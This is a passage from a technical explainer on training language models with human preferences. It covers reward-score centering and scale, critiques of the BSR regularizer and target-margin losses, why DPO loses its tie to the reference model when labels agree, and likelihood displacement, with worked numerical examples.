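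Centered scores also don't measure absolute quality. If one pair has a good and an excellent answer, and another has a bad and a terrible one, the centering term pulls the midpoint of each pair towards zero, so the good answer can score lower than the bad one. A score above zero then means roughly "better than the typical training response to this prompt".

TRL, an open-source library for training language models, offers the centering term as an option. Its documentation page, Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, recommends a weight of 0.01, but the term was still off by default in August 2026. EasyDeL's *reward config*, from another training library, turns it on by default with a weight of 0.1. *BaseReward* (2025), a paper on a reward model for text and images, tested weights from 0 to 0.1 and left the term out of its default recipe. A developer who only needs to rank responses to the same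 prompt has little reason to include it.

Naik and colleagues published a reinforcement-learning method in 2024 that is also called reward centering but is unrelated to the centering described here. Their method subtracts an agent's average reward over time in tasks that never end.

### How the scale changes the KL trade-off

The best language model depends on the rewards and the KL penalty coefficient β only through their ratio, so multiplying every reward by k has the same effect as dividing β by k. For example, tripling the scale of the rewards is equivalent to making the KL penalty one third as strong.

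If two responses are equally likely under the reference model, the optimal policy is e^(gap/β) times as likely to produce the higher-scoring one as the other, where "gap" is the difference between their rewards.

| Reward gap | β | Odds at the optimum | Share of the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 403 | 99.8% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 7.4 | 88% |

The last column counts only these two responses. Tripling the score gap at β = 0.5 makes the lower-scoring response's probability nearly zero, and tripling β as well restores the original odds.

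The growth of margins on single labels also affects this trade-off. If 80% of people prefer response A to response B and the reward model learns this correctly, the gap is 1.39 and the odds at β = 0.5 are 16. If the dataset has only one label for the pair and training widens the gap to 5, the odds are about 22,000. The ranking is the same in both cases. Training a reward model for another epoch can therefore let the policy move further from the reference model during reinforcement learning, even if the reward model's accuracy and β stay the same.

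The gaps between scores grow unevenly. Responses that are easy to tell apart can gain large margins while difficult pairs stay near zero. A developer could cancel the growth by raising β if all gaps grew by the same factor, but no single β corrects both kinds of pair. TRL records the minimum, mean and maximum reward and the average margin during training, according to Hugging Face. Developers can therefore see drift in the level separately from drift in the scale.

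The scale also matters in an ensemble that averages its members' scores. A reward model whose scores are twice as spread out has twice the influence on the average, whether or not it is more reliable.

### Normalising scores after training

Developers can adjust scores after the reward model is trained. According to Hugging Face, a common way to fix the level is to subtract the model's average score. This shifts every score by the same constant, so the level can still differ between prompts. Then dividing by the standard deviation also fixes the overall scale, so a given β has about the same effect with different reward models.

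Some reinforcement learning methods take each group of responses to the same prompt, subtract the group's mean reward from each reward, and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training promotes or suppresses a response. This normalisation removes the level and scale of each group's rewards, including any constant C(x) added to every reward for prompt x. It also discards the size of the differences within a group, so scores of 0 and 10 give advantages of −1 and 1, as do scores of 1.00 and 1.01.

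Group normalisation preserves the shape of the score distribution. In a group of eight responses with evenly spaced scores, the best response has an advantage of 1.5. If seven responses score 0 and one scores higher, the outlier has an advantage of 2.6, whether its score is 8 or 80. *SoliReward* (2025), which trains reward models for generated video, reports a problem of this kind. Top-ranked videos received larger advantages from an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model than from one whose training data also included ties.

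*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies a similar normalisation to software-engineering agents. It compares several attempts at the same task and fits Bradley–Terry scores to the comparisons. It standardises the scores within each task and outcome group because scores from different tasks are not on a common scale. It then shrinks the standardised scores that are close to zero, so that small differences have little influence on training.

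Shifting or rescaling a reward model's scores cannot correct a wrong ranking. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, with five fine-tuning runs from each of five pretrained models. Accuracy on held-out in-distribution data was nearly identical across the reward models, with a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points on the two tasks with human preference data. Yet two reward models built from different pretrained models disagreed about the best of 16 responses more than half the time. Best-of-n sampling doesn't depend on the level or scale of the scores, so the models must have ranked the responses differently.

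### Hidden-state norms and the batch-wise penalty

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim about scale in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. They argue that Bradley–Terry training spreads out the reward model's internal states and that this spread is the main source of overoptimization. By overoptimization they mean that the model keeps improving on familiar data while it stagnates or gets worse on unfamiliar data.

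Their argument starts from the last layer. The score is the product of a weight vector W and the hidden state h, the network's internal representation of the prompt and response:

r(x, y) = ‖W‖ · ‖h(x, y)‖ · cos ψ,

where ‖·‖ denotes length, or norm, and ψ is the angle between the two vectors. The margin is likewise ‖W‖ times the distance between the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses, times a cosine. In models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, ‖W‖ stayed within about 2% of its starting value of 1. The distance between hidden states grew throughout the epoch, and so did its variation between pairs.

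Hong and colleagues attribute the constancy of ‖W‖ to its small gradient, whose size is σ(−m) times the distance between the hidden states. The distance is small early in training, and σ(−m) is small later. The learning rate may be a simpler reason. One epoch of 51,200 pairs in batches of 128 takes 400 steps, and for the 3-billion-parameter models the learning rate peaked at 3 × 10⁻⁶ and decayed linearly. They don't name the optimizer, but if it was Adam, an entry of W could move by only about 0.0006, or 3% of its typical starting size. The many parameters below the last layer can together change the hidden states far more. On either explanation, the growth in the distance between the hidden states is the same growth seen in the margin, measured one layer earlier.

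The inference from distance to norm is weaker, because two hidden states can lie far apart and have the same norm if they point in different directions. In the plots for Llama-3.2-3B, the norms lie between about 90.75 and 92.75. With ‖W‖ = 1, a score of 3 at a norm of 92 implies a cosine of about 0.03 between the hidden state and W, and increasing the norm by 2 at that angle raises the score by less than 0.1. If these plots represent individual responses, differences in score come almost entirely from direction.

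#### What the penalty constrains

The proposed remedy is batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization (BSR). It averages the rewards of all chosen and rejected responses in a training batch, squares that average, and adds λ times the result to the loss. Hong and colleagues say that BSR restrains extreme rewards.

The objection to reward centering applies even more strongly to BSR, which constrains the average score of a batch but still lets the levels of individual prompts differ. A batch with the pairs (50, −50) and (5, −5) averages zero and so has no penalty, although one margin is 100. A batch with the pairs (11, 1) and (−1, −11) also has no penalty, whereas Eisenstein's term would be 144 for each pair.

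Hong and colleagues support their description with a gradient proportional to each response's own reward, but that gradient does not follow from their formula. The derivative of the square of the batch average is proportional to the average and is the same for every score in the batch, so an outlier with a score of 50 receives the same gradient as a response with a score of 0.

Random batches add a small second effect. Let c be the midpoint of a pair's two scores, and let a batch contain B independently drawn pairs. The expected penalty is

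λ · [ (mean of c)² + (variance of c)/B ].

The second term discourages differences in level between prompts, but with λ = 0.001 and B = 128 its weight is only about 0.000008. Neither term contains a margin.

A penalty on the midpoint could still limit the margin indirectly, because scores share parameters. If the score were w times a single feature, and the feature were 3 for the chosen response and 1 for the rejected one, the margin and the midpoint would both equal 2w, so penalizing the midpoint would also limit the margin. As evidence, Hong and colleagues report that models trained with BSR had a narrower range of hidden-state norms, and that the range changed less when prompts and responses were unfamiliar. They do not compare the margins of reward models trained with and without BSR, which would test the effect directly.

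#### Four tests of generalisation

For the main comparison, Hong and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human labellers. The training prompts came from UltraFeedback, a dataset with responses from 17 language models. They tested the reward models in four settings:

- In-domain: the training prompts, with other responses from the same 17 models.
- Prompt-disjoint: new prompts, with responses from the same 17 models.
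- Response-disjoint: the training prompts, with responses from four other models.
- Mutual-disjoint: new prompts, with responses from the four other models.

The in-domain measure is accuracy on pairs. The other three use Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that the reward model orders the same way as ArmoRM minus the share it orders the opposite way. Without ties, a τ of 0.6 means agreement on 80% of pairs. Each cell shows the result for the plain logistic loss, then the result with BSR at λ = 0.001.

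| Base model | In-domain (accuracy) | Prompt-disjoint (τ) | Response-disjoint (τ) | Mutual-disjoint (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.8132 / 0.8130 | 0.6157 / 0.6198 | 0.5115 / 0.5246 | 0.5065 / 0.5206 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.8415 / 0.8423 | 0.6835 / 0.6849 | 0.5601 / 0.5618 | 0.5566 / 0.5573 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.8478 / 0.8491 | 0.6790 / 0.7020 | 0.6195 / 0.6402 | 0.6090 / 0.6306 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.8496 / 0.8541 | 0.7050 / 0.7202 | 0.5917 / 0.5991 | 0.5870 / 0.6106 |

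BSR did better in 15 of the 16 comparisons, all but the in-domain test for the smallest model. Hong and colleagues nonetheless describe it as best in every setting. The largest gain in τ is 0.024, or 1.2 percentage points of pairwise agreement, and the smallest is 0.0007. They trained each model with four random seeds, but the full results table doesn't include the variation between seeds, so the smallest differences may be noise. Unfamiliar response models had a much larger effect than the choice of loss. For the plain Qwen2.5 3B reward model, τ fell from 0.705 to 0.587 when the new prompts came with responses from new models.

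The same experiment included three other losses that test whether growing margins caused the poor generalisation. If they did, a hinge loss should help, because it stops widening a margin once the margin reaches a set value, but it beat the plain loss in only 5 of the 16 comparisons. A second loss divides the margin by √(r_c² + r_r²), so multiplying both scores by a positive constant doesn't change the loss. This removes the incentive to increase the scale, yet this loss gave the worst result in all 16 comparisons.

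The third loss adds −log σ(r_c) − log σ(−r_r) to push the scores further apart. It did worse than the plain loss everywhere, as Hong and colleagues predicted. But it also pushes the scores of chosen responses above zero and those of rejected responses below zero across all prompts. This constrains the level of the scores, which could be harmful apart from the effect of spreading them. The comparisons suggest that BSR slightly improves ranking, but why it does so remains unclear.

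#### Results in reinforcement learning

Hong and colleagues next used the Qwen2.5 3B reward models to train a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. They sampled two responses per prompt, so only the difference between the two rewards mattered and the level cancelled. The score that ArmoRM gave to the language model's responses stagnated in the second half of training with the plain reward model, but kept rising with the BSR reward model.

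The second experiment used reward models with 8 billion parameters and a larger, higher-quality preference dataset. It evaluated responses with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares them with a baseline model's responses and a correction reduces the influence of length.

| Language model | Average response length | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2,247 | 2.59% |
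| Plain reward model | 2,180 | 8.41% |
| BSR reward model | 1,337 | 9.02% |

The abstract reports a 7% increase in win rate and a 40% reduction in length. The 7% is relative. The win rate rose by 0.61 percentage points, which could easily be chance. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 9% has a standard error of about 1 point if each comparison counts as an independent win or loss. The 40% compares the final model with the model before reinforcement learning. The final model's responses were also 39% shorter than those of the model trained on the plain reward, far too large a difference to be noise.

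Both runs used β = 0.05, but the reward scales may have differed. During training, rewards ranged from about −11 to −5 for the plain 8-billion-parameter model and from about −1 to 1 for the BSR model. If these ranges reflect the reward scales, the KL penalty was effectively about one third as strong in the plain run as in the BSR run. A fair comparison would match the scales or compare the models at equal KL divergence. This concern is smaller in the first experiment, where the two ranges were similar. A difference in scale also does not readily explain the shorter responses. A stronger penalty should keep the language model closer to its starting point, where responses averaged 2,247, but the BSR run moved further from that length.

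A change in how the reward model ranks responses is a more likely reason. RM-Bench tests reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect responses in different styles. The response with the more elaborate style is incorrect in its hard comparisons and correct in its easy ones.

| λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain loss) | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
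| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

As λ increased, accuracy rose on the hard comparisons and fell on the easy ones, while overall accuracy stayed flat. One would expect this pattern if the reward model relied less on length and formatting, and it fits with the shorter responses. The abstract's "more than 5%" gain on complex tasks holds in percentage points only for λ = 0.01. The reinforcement learning run used the reward model with λ = 0.001, which gained 4.3 points. The λ = 0 model was another team's published checkpoint, so differences between it and the other models may partly reflect other training choices. This problem doesn't affect the trend among the three BSR models.

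*When Distance Distracts* (2025) examines how the distance between a pair's hidden states affects updates under the Bradley–Terry loss, and proposes a normalised version of the loss, NormBT. At the same margin, doubling this distance doubles the gradient in the last layer. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a regularizer under which the best predicted preference lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the margin has a finite best value.

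### Margin terms from preference ratings

Some datasets record how strongly a labeller prefers a response. Meta used such ratings for the reward models of Llama 2 in 2023 by subtracting a target margin M inside the loss:

loss = −log σ(m − M) = log(1 + e^(M − m)).

M is larger for pairs with a clearer preference. TRL still supports this loss for datasets with a column of target margins.

A target margin M pushes scores further apart. Suppose the chosen response scores 1 point more than the rejected one and M = 3. The ranking is already right, but the loss is log(1 + e²) = 2.13, compared with 0.31 without the target. The loss still pushes the scores apart when the gap m reaches the target. At m = 3, the gradient has size 0.5, as large as that of the plain loss for two tied responses.

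When labels conflict, adding a target margin raises the best margin but keeps it finite. If 80% of the labels favour response A, a target margin of 3 on every label raises the best margin from 1.39 to about 4.1. For two responses that are equally likely under the reference model, this raises the odds of A over the other response at β = 0.5 from 16 to about 3,600. Adding a target margin without changing β therefore also weakens the KL penalty.

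*HelpSteer2-Preference* compares this loss with one that multiplies the logistic loss by the rating instead of shifting the margin. In its dataset, the rating is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Multiplying the loss by 3 has the same effect as including the pair three times. The table compares the gradient sizes for a rating of 3.

| Margin m | Plain loss | Target margin of 3 | Loss scaled by 3 |
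|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.881 | 0.807 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.500 | 0.142 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.119 | 0.020 |

The target-margin loss and the scaled loss both have a large gradient on a pair with a small margin, but the scaled loss's gradient shrinks much sooner. Late in training under gradient flow, a single free margin is 3 higher with the target-margin loss than with the plain loss, but only log 3 ≈ 1.1 higher with the scaled loss.

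On RewardBench, reward models trained from the same 70-billion-parameter language model scored 91.5 with the plain loss, 91.5 with the target margin and 92.7 with the scaled loss. When training started from a regression reward model instead, the scores were 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7. In the first comparison, the target margin raised the safety score from 90.5 to 94.6 but lowered the reasoning score from 97.9 to 94.8. The results favour the scaled loss as a way to use ratings, at least on this dataset of 6,766 training pairs. The researchers do not report the spread of reward scores for each loss, so it is unclear whether score scale affected the results.

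*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a more recent reward model for role-playing dialogue, replaces the ratings with a target margin that the model computes itself. This margin is the language-modelling loss on the rejected response minus the loss on the chosen one, so it is positive when the chosen response is easier for the network to predict and negative when it is harder. With a score difference of 1, a target margin of 2 gives a loss of 1.31 and a target margin of −2 gives 0.05. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs where the network's predictions agree with the label, and less to pairs where they disagree and the label may be wrong. Fang and colleagues report a 13% improvement in ranking over the plain Bradley–Terry loss, but that is for the full method, which also adds training pairs from unlabelled data.

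## Why DPO's tie to the reference model weakens when every label agrees

DPO's β comes from the KL penalty in RLHF, but the DPO loss has no explicit KL term. Azar and colleagues argued that when all labels for a pair agree, β has no effect on the best solution, so the loss no longer keeps the model close to its reference.

### The argument and its premises

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and everyone prefers A. The conclusion follows in three steps.

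1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a certain preference for A requires an infinite reward difference r_A − r_B.
2. The best model under the KL-penalized objective satisfies π(B)/π(A) = [π_ref(B)/π_ref(A)] · exp(−(r_A − r_B)/β).
3. With an infinite reward difference, the exponential is zero for every positive β. The best model therefore gives B a probability of zero, even if the reference model favoured B.

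The effect grows with agreement. If a share p of people prefers A to B, the reward difference is log(p/(1 − p)), and the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). The table shows this factor.

| Share preferring A | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.0 million | 4 | 1.15 |
| 90% | 3.5 billion | 9 | 1.25 |
| 99% | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 99 | 1.58 |
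| 99.9% | 10³⁰ | 999 | 2.00 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | infinite |

A developer can offset stronger agreement by raising β in every row except the last.

Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log-odds. They show that if the Bradley–Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO both maximize the average log-odds that people prefer the model's response, minus the KL penalty. Log-odds have no upper limit, and they give great weight to small increases in preferences that are already almost certain. Raising a preference from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, slightly more than the 2.2 added by raising it from 50% to 90%. Their alternative, IPO, uses the preference probability itself, which cannot exceed 1.

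Labels are often unanimous, even though people may rarely all agree. If 80% of people prefer A to B, three independent labels all favour A 51% of the time. If there is only one label, it favours B 20% of the time, and the optimum then gives zero probability to A, even though most people prefer it.

Hu, He and Wipf (2024) conclude in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that for any dataset with two responses and one label per prompt, the minimizers of the DPO loss don't depend on the reference model, whatever the value of β. The loss on a pair goes to zero when the rejected response has zero probability and the chosen response has any positive probability, whatever positive probabilities the reference model gives them. They extend the result to variants of DPO that replace the KL divergence with other measures of distance. If every preference probability lies strictly between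 0 and 1, β works as intended, and the optimum approaches the reference model as β grows and puts all its probability on the single most preferred response as β shrinks to zero.

### What β still does during training

At any finite margin m, β determines how far the model has moved from the reference model, because the gap h equals m/β. The table shows the gap needed for a margin of 5.

| β | h at m = 5 | Change in the odds of chosen over rejected |
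|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 500 nats | 10²¹⁷ |
| 0.1 | 50 nats | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 0.5 | 10 nats | 22,000 |
| 1 | 5 nats | 148 |

A factor of 5 × 10²¹ can correspond to a modest change in the probability of each token. If the whole change comes from a rejected response of 200 tokens, its tokens become about 22% less likely on average.

β also affects how large h becomes in a training run of fixed length. Under the gradient-flow equation derived earlier for a single free gap, the gap at t = 10,000 is about 46 nats for β = 0.1, 16 nats for β = 0.5 and 9 nats for β = 1. A larger β thus keeps the model closer to its reference at this point, although h has no upper limit in any of the three cases. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, make the same distinction: β can limit how fast training approaches a degenerate solution, but it cannot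 change the destination.

### Very different models can have almost no loss

A large h does not by itself mean that the model has moved far from its reference in KL divergence. In the example with two responses, B may hold half of the reference model's probability. In a language model, any one long response holds almost none. Take a rejected response with a log-probability of −115 under the reference model and a chosen response with −120. At least three kinds of model bring the DPO loss on this pair to zero or arbitrarily close to it:

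- The reference model with the rejected response removed and the other probabilities rescaled. Its KL divergence from the reference model is about 10⁻⁵⁰ nats.
- A model that always writes the chosen response. Its KL divergence is 120 nats.
- A model that almost always writes some unrelated response with a reference log-probability of −300, while the chosen response keeps a tiny positive probability. Its KL divergence is about 300 nats.

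The KL-penalized objective would charge these models very different amounts, but the DPO loss treats them as equally good.

Fisch and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model has a separate parameter for each response. Then, for any β, every global minimizer of the DPO loss has an infinite log-ratio gap on every pair. A model is a minimizer exactly when it gives every rejected response zero probability and every chosen response positive probability. That positive probability can be arbitrarily small, so the minimizers include models that almost never write a chosen response.

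An example with three possible responses shows how the loss can favour such a model. The loss in the last row uses β = 0.1.

| | Reference model | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of chosen response | 0.3 | 0.6 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Probability of rejected response | 0.3 | 0.01 | 10⁻³⁰ |
| Probability of third response | 0.4 | 0.39 | almost 1 |
| h | 0 | 4.1 | 55.3 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.509 | 0.004 |

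Model 1 has doubled the probability of the chosen response and nearly eliminated the rejected one. Model 2 almost never writes either response, yet its loss is less than a hundredth of Model 1's.

The theorem identifies the models that minimize the loss, but not which of them training approaches. Some minimizers are harmless, such as the reference model with the rejected responses removed. Fisch and colleagues therefore also study gradient descent in a bag-of-words model, which draws every token independently from the same distribution. Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, the chosen response is "a b" and the rejected one is "a c". All three tokens start out equally likely. Training makes b more likely and c less likely, but leaves the score of a unchanged because both responses contain it. The probability of "a b" rises from 0.11 to 0.16 at h = 2, then falls to 0.007 by h = 10, when the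 model generates "b b" 99% of the time. The example shows that gradient descent can move towards a degenerate minimizer, though real language models choose each token in context and need not behave this way.

### Whether a separate reward model protects the language model

If unanimous labels push the optimal reward gap to infinity, RLHF should have the same problem as DPO. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is more robust in practice because its reward model is underfitted. Training stops while the reward gap is still finite, so the KL penalty can still limit how far the policy moves from the reference model. DPO trains no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with Azar's paper, repeats the explanation and adds that DPO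 may converge to always giving the same response.

The reward model's loss can't be the explanation, because it has no minimum either, just like DPO's. The protection must come from early stopping, limited capacity or explicit regularization, all of which can limit DPO too. Azar and colleagues cite earlier RLHF work on the importance of regularizing the reward function, but they make this argument without comparing the margins that reward models and DPO reach in practice.

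At equal margins, RLHF and DPO allow the same departure from the reference model. With β = 0.1, the RLHF optimum for a reward gap of 3 has h = 30 nats, as does a DPO policy with a margin of 3. A separate reward model can still help in three ways.

A reward model's scores are fixed before reinforcement learning begins. If two responses' scores differ by 3 and β = 0.1, the training objective favors shifting their log-probability ratio by 30 nats from the reference model and no further, however long training lasts. DPO computes the margin from the language model's own probabilities, so every step that widens the margin also changes the language model.

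Developers can also measure the spread of the scores before choosing β, whereas in DPO they choose β before they know what margins training will produce.

Finally, reinforcement learning applies the KL penalty to responses that the model generates during training. If the model drifted to an unrelated response with a log-probability of −300 under the reference model, the penalty would be about 30 at β = 0.1. DPO trained on a fixed dataset never computes its loss on that response.

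Fisch and colleagues likewise argue that explicit reward models are easier to regularize, and use one to supply finite targets for the language model. They note that any reward model with finite scores predicts preferences strictly between 0 and 1, which rules out infinite gaps. Finite gaps can still be very large, since a reward gap of 20 allows h = 200 nats at β = 0.1.

### Objections to the argument

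Azar and colleagues' argument is about an optimum, and a short training run may end far from it. They mention early stopping as a remedy. Hu and colleagues attribute the resemblance between DPO models and their references in practice to implicit constraints such as early stopping, which are not part of the loss.

Hu and colleagues argue that relying on these constraints has a drawback. DPO's derivation assumes that the model can reach the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective. They prove that when a constraint limits which models training can reach, the best DPO model can differ from the best RLHF model, even if RLHF uses the true reward. As an illustration, they trained models that choose among three responses and added the same penalty on the squared size of the policy to both losses. The DPO and RLHF solutions were nearly identical without the penalty and grew further apart as it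 increased. Because the two losses have different scales, the same penalty may constrain one model more than the other, so the test does not show how large the difference would be in ordinary training. It does support the narrower point that early stopping in DPO is not an exact substitute for the KL penalty.

Another objection is that the argument treats the probability of each response as freely adjustable. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out that a language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it cannot represent most reward functions exactly. DPO then finds the closest match to the true preferences among those the model can represent, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data.

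In one example, three responses, U, V and W, have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single parameter, θ, and gives U, V and W probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. In the reference model, θ = 0, so all three are equally likely. If most comparisons are between U and W, DPO raises θ to make U more likely than W. Raising θ also makes V, the best response, less likely, and the average reward falls below the reference model's. This can happen even with unlimited data that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

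In the same model, limited capacity can restore the effect of β. Suppose every label agrees with the true ranking, and the data contain ten comparisons of U with W, one of V with U and one of V with W. The ten comparisons favour a positive θ and the other two a negative one. No θ can satisfy them all, so the loss is lowest at a finite value, θ ≈ 1.08/β. A larger β therefore keeps the best solution closer to the reference model, even though every pair has unanimous labels.

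For a large language model, this is a weak safeguard. Azar's conclusion holds if the model can keep widening the gap on every pair at once, even if it can't adjust every probability freely. That is plausible with billions of parameters and perhaps 100,000 pairs. Even then, changes made to fit the training pairs also alter the probabilities of other responses, which is a separate concern that Gopalan and colleagues raise.

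### A constraint relative to the reference model's own preferences

Even when labels disagree and β works as intended, DPO constrains only the change from the reference model. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes DPO as learning how the trained model should deviate from its starting point. The same deviation can be too large on one prompt and too small on another.

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) considers a reference model that is already right on some prompts. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B, and the reference model matches this preference by writing A four times as often as B. With β = 1, DPO multiplies these odds by 4, so A becomes 16 times as likely as B. The paper proves, under mild conditions, that DPO, IPO and a broad family of related losses can't improve the model on prompts where the reference is poor without also moving it away from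 the optimum on prompts where the reference is already right.

Whether this is a fault depends on the goal. Hu and colleagues want the model's probabilities to match the distribution of human preferences. RLHF's KL-penalized objective instead balances reward against distance from the reference model, and its optimum has the same odds of 16.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, study prompts on which the reference model strongly favours the rejected response. Suppose it gives the chosen response a log-probability 20 nats below the rejected one's. If the true probability of preferring the chosen response is 80% and β = 0.1, the RLHF optimum raises the chosen response's log-probability by 13.9 nats relative to the rejected one's, which leaves it 6.1 nats behind. DPO with accurate preference probabilities has the same optimum, so neither method guarantees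 that the chosen response becomes the more likely one. The algebra therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the RLHF optimum makes the chosen response more likely than the rejected one.

With a single label, DPO has no finite target, so enough training would eventually close the gap of 20 nats. Yang and colleagues argue that shrinking gradients can prevent this. The size of this effect depends on β and on the reference model. At β = 0.1, a gap of 20 nats closes at a margin of 2, where the gradient is still about a quarter of its initial size. A gap of 60 nats closes at a margin of 6, where the gradient is only 0.5% of its initial size, so a short run could easily end before reaching it. Yang and colleagues also state that the gradient is small when the reference model strongly favours the rejected response, but this is wrong at the start of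 training, when the margin is zero and the gradient has size 0.5 for every pair.

A difference in length alone can produce a large initial gap in log probability. If each token has a probability of one half, a chosen response that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a log probability about 69 nats lower. This gap reflects length more than quality, so a model may have learned the preference even if it still gives the rejected response a higher total probability after training.

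## How chosen and rejected responses both lose probability under DPO

DPO can make a chosen response less likely while making it more likely relative to the rejected one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. By their definition, displacement has occurred if training lowered both the preference loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses in the training set. A single pair shows displacement if its chosen response has a lower log-probability after training. The definition doesn't include the rejected response's log-probability, but if the chosen response's log-probability falls and the gap h still grows, the rejected response's log-probability must have fallen further.

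The probabilities of all responses to a prompt sum to 1, so other responses gain whatever the chosen and rejected ones lose. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the responses that gain are as good as the chosen one, as a paraphrase would be, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for example because they mean the opposite. Almost any displacement does harm on a maths problem, which has few correct answers, whereas a request for a recipe has many good ones. Razin and colleagues suggest that catastrophic displacement explains earlier reports of DPO lowering scores on maths and reasoning benchmarks.

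The effect also appears on test data. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compares log-probabilities before and after DPO and finds that far fewer responses, chosen or rejected, remain in the region of highest likelihood.

### Why the loss allows displacement but does not explain it

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities, so models A and B in the first section had the same loss. They would also score the same on any accuracy measure based on that difference. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, study how often training shifts the odds between two responses towards the preferred one. They point out that both responses may lose probability even when the odds shift this way, so a high score doesn't establish that the model writes better text.

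The loss is indifferent between A and B, but that doesn't explain why training would arrive at B. The explanation has to come from the gradients. Let g_c be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters, and g_r the gradient for the rejected response. A small gradient step on this pair moves the parameters in the direction g_c − g_r. The two log-probabilities then change in proportion to

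chosen: ‖g_c‖² − g_c · g_r

rejected: g_c · g_r − ‖g_r‖².

The chosen response loses probability when g_c · g_r is larger than ‖g_c‖². This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and g_r to be longer than g_c. For example, suppose g_c = (1, 0) and g_r = (3, 1). The part of the step that raises the chosen response adds 1 to the chosen log-probability, but the part that lowers the rejected response subtracts 3, for a net change of −2. The rejected log-probability changes by 3 − 10 = −7, so the gap grows by 5 and the loss falls.

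The chosen response can't lose probability if the gradients are at right angles or have the same length, but their lengths commonly differ. The log-probability of a token with probability p has a slope of 1 − p with respect to its own logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. The slope is 0.01 for a token with a probability of 99% and 0.99 for a token with a probability of 1%, so a likely chosen response often has a shorter gradient than an unlikely rejected one.

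### A three-token example

A small example shows where the lost probability goes. A language model turns the text so far into a vector called the hidden state. Each token in the vocabulary also has a vector, called its unembedding. The token's logit is the dot product of these two vectors, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, both responses are one token long, and the unembeddings are fixed, so training can change only the hidden state. Training to raise the chosen logit and lower the rejected one moves the hidden state along the difference between their unembeddings, (2, 1) − (2, 0) = (0, 1). The table shows the effect of a small step of size η in this direction.

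| Token | Unembedding | Probability | Change in logit | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | (2, 1) | 0.6 | +η | −0.2η |
| Rejected | (2, 0) | 0.1 | 0 | −1.2η |
| Third | (0, 2) | 0.3 | +2η | +0.8η |

The change in a token's log-probability is the change in its logit minus the probability-weighted average change across all the logits. Here that average is 0.6 × η + 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 2η = 1.2η. The chosen token's logit rises by only η, so its probability falls, even though the gap between the chosen and rejected tokens' log-probabilities grows by η.

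The chosen and rejected unembeddings have the same first coordinate, so only the second coordinate remains in their difference. The third token has a larger second coordinate than the chosen token, so training promotes the third token most, although it appears in neither response.

If the hidden state keeps moving in this direction, the third token takes nearly all the probability. The losses in the table are for β = 0.1.

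| h | Chosen | Rejected | Third | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.025 | 0.56 | 0.644 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.005 | 0.78 | 0.598 |
| 5 | 0.013 | 0.00001 | 0.99 | 0.474 |

### Which tokens gain probability

Razin and colleagues analyse this mechanism under the unconstrained features assumption, which treats every hidden state as a freely trainable set of numbers instead of the output of a network. The model's parameters are then the hidden states and the unembeddings, and both change under gradient flow. For a single pair of one-token responses, the log-probability of the chosen token changes at a rate proportional to

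(1 − p_c)‖W_c‖² + p_r‖W_r‖² + (1 − p_c + p_r)‖s‖² − (1 − p_c + p_r) W_c · W_r − Σ p_z W_z · (W_c − W_r).

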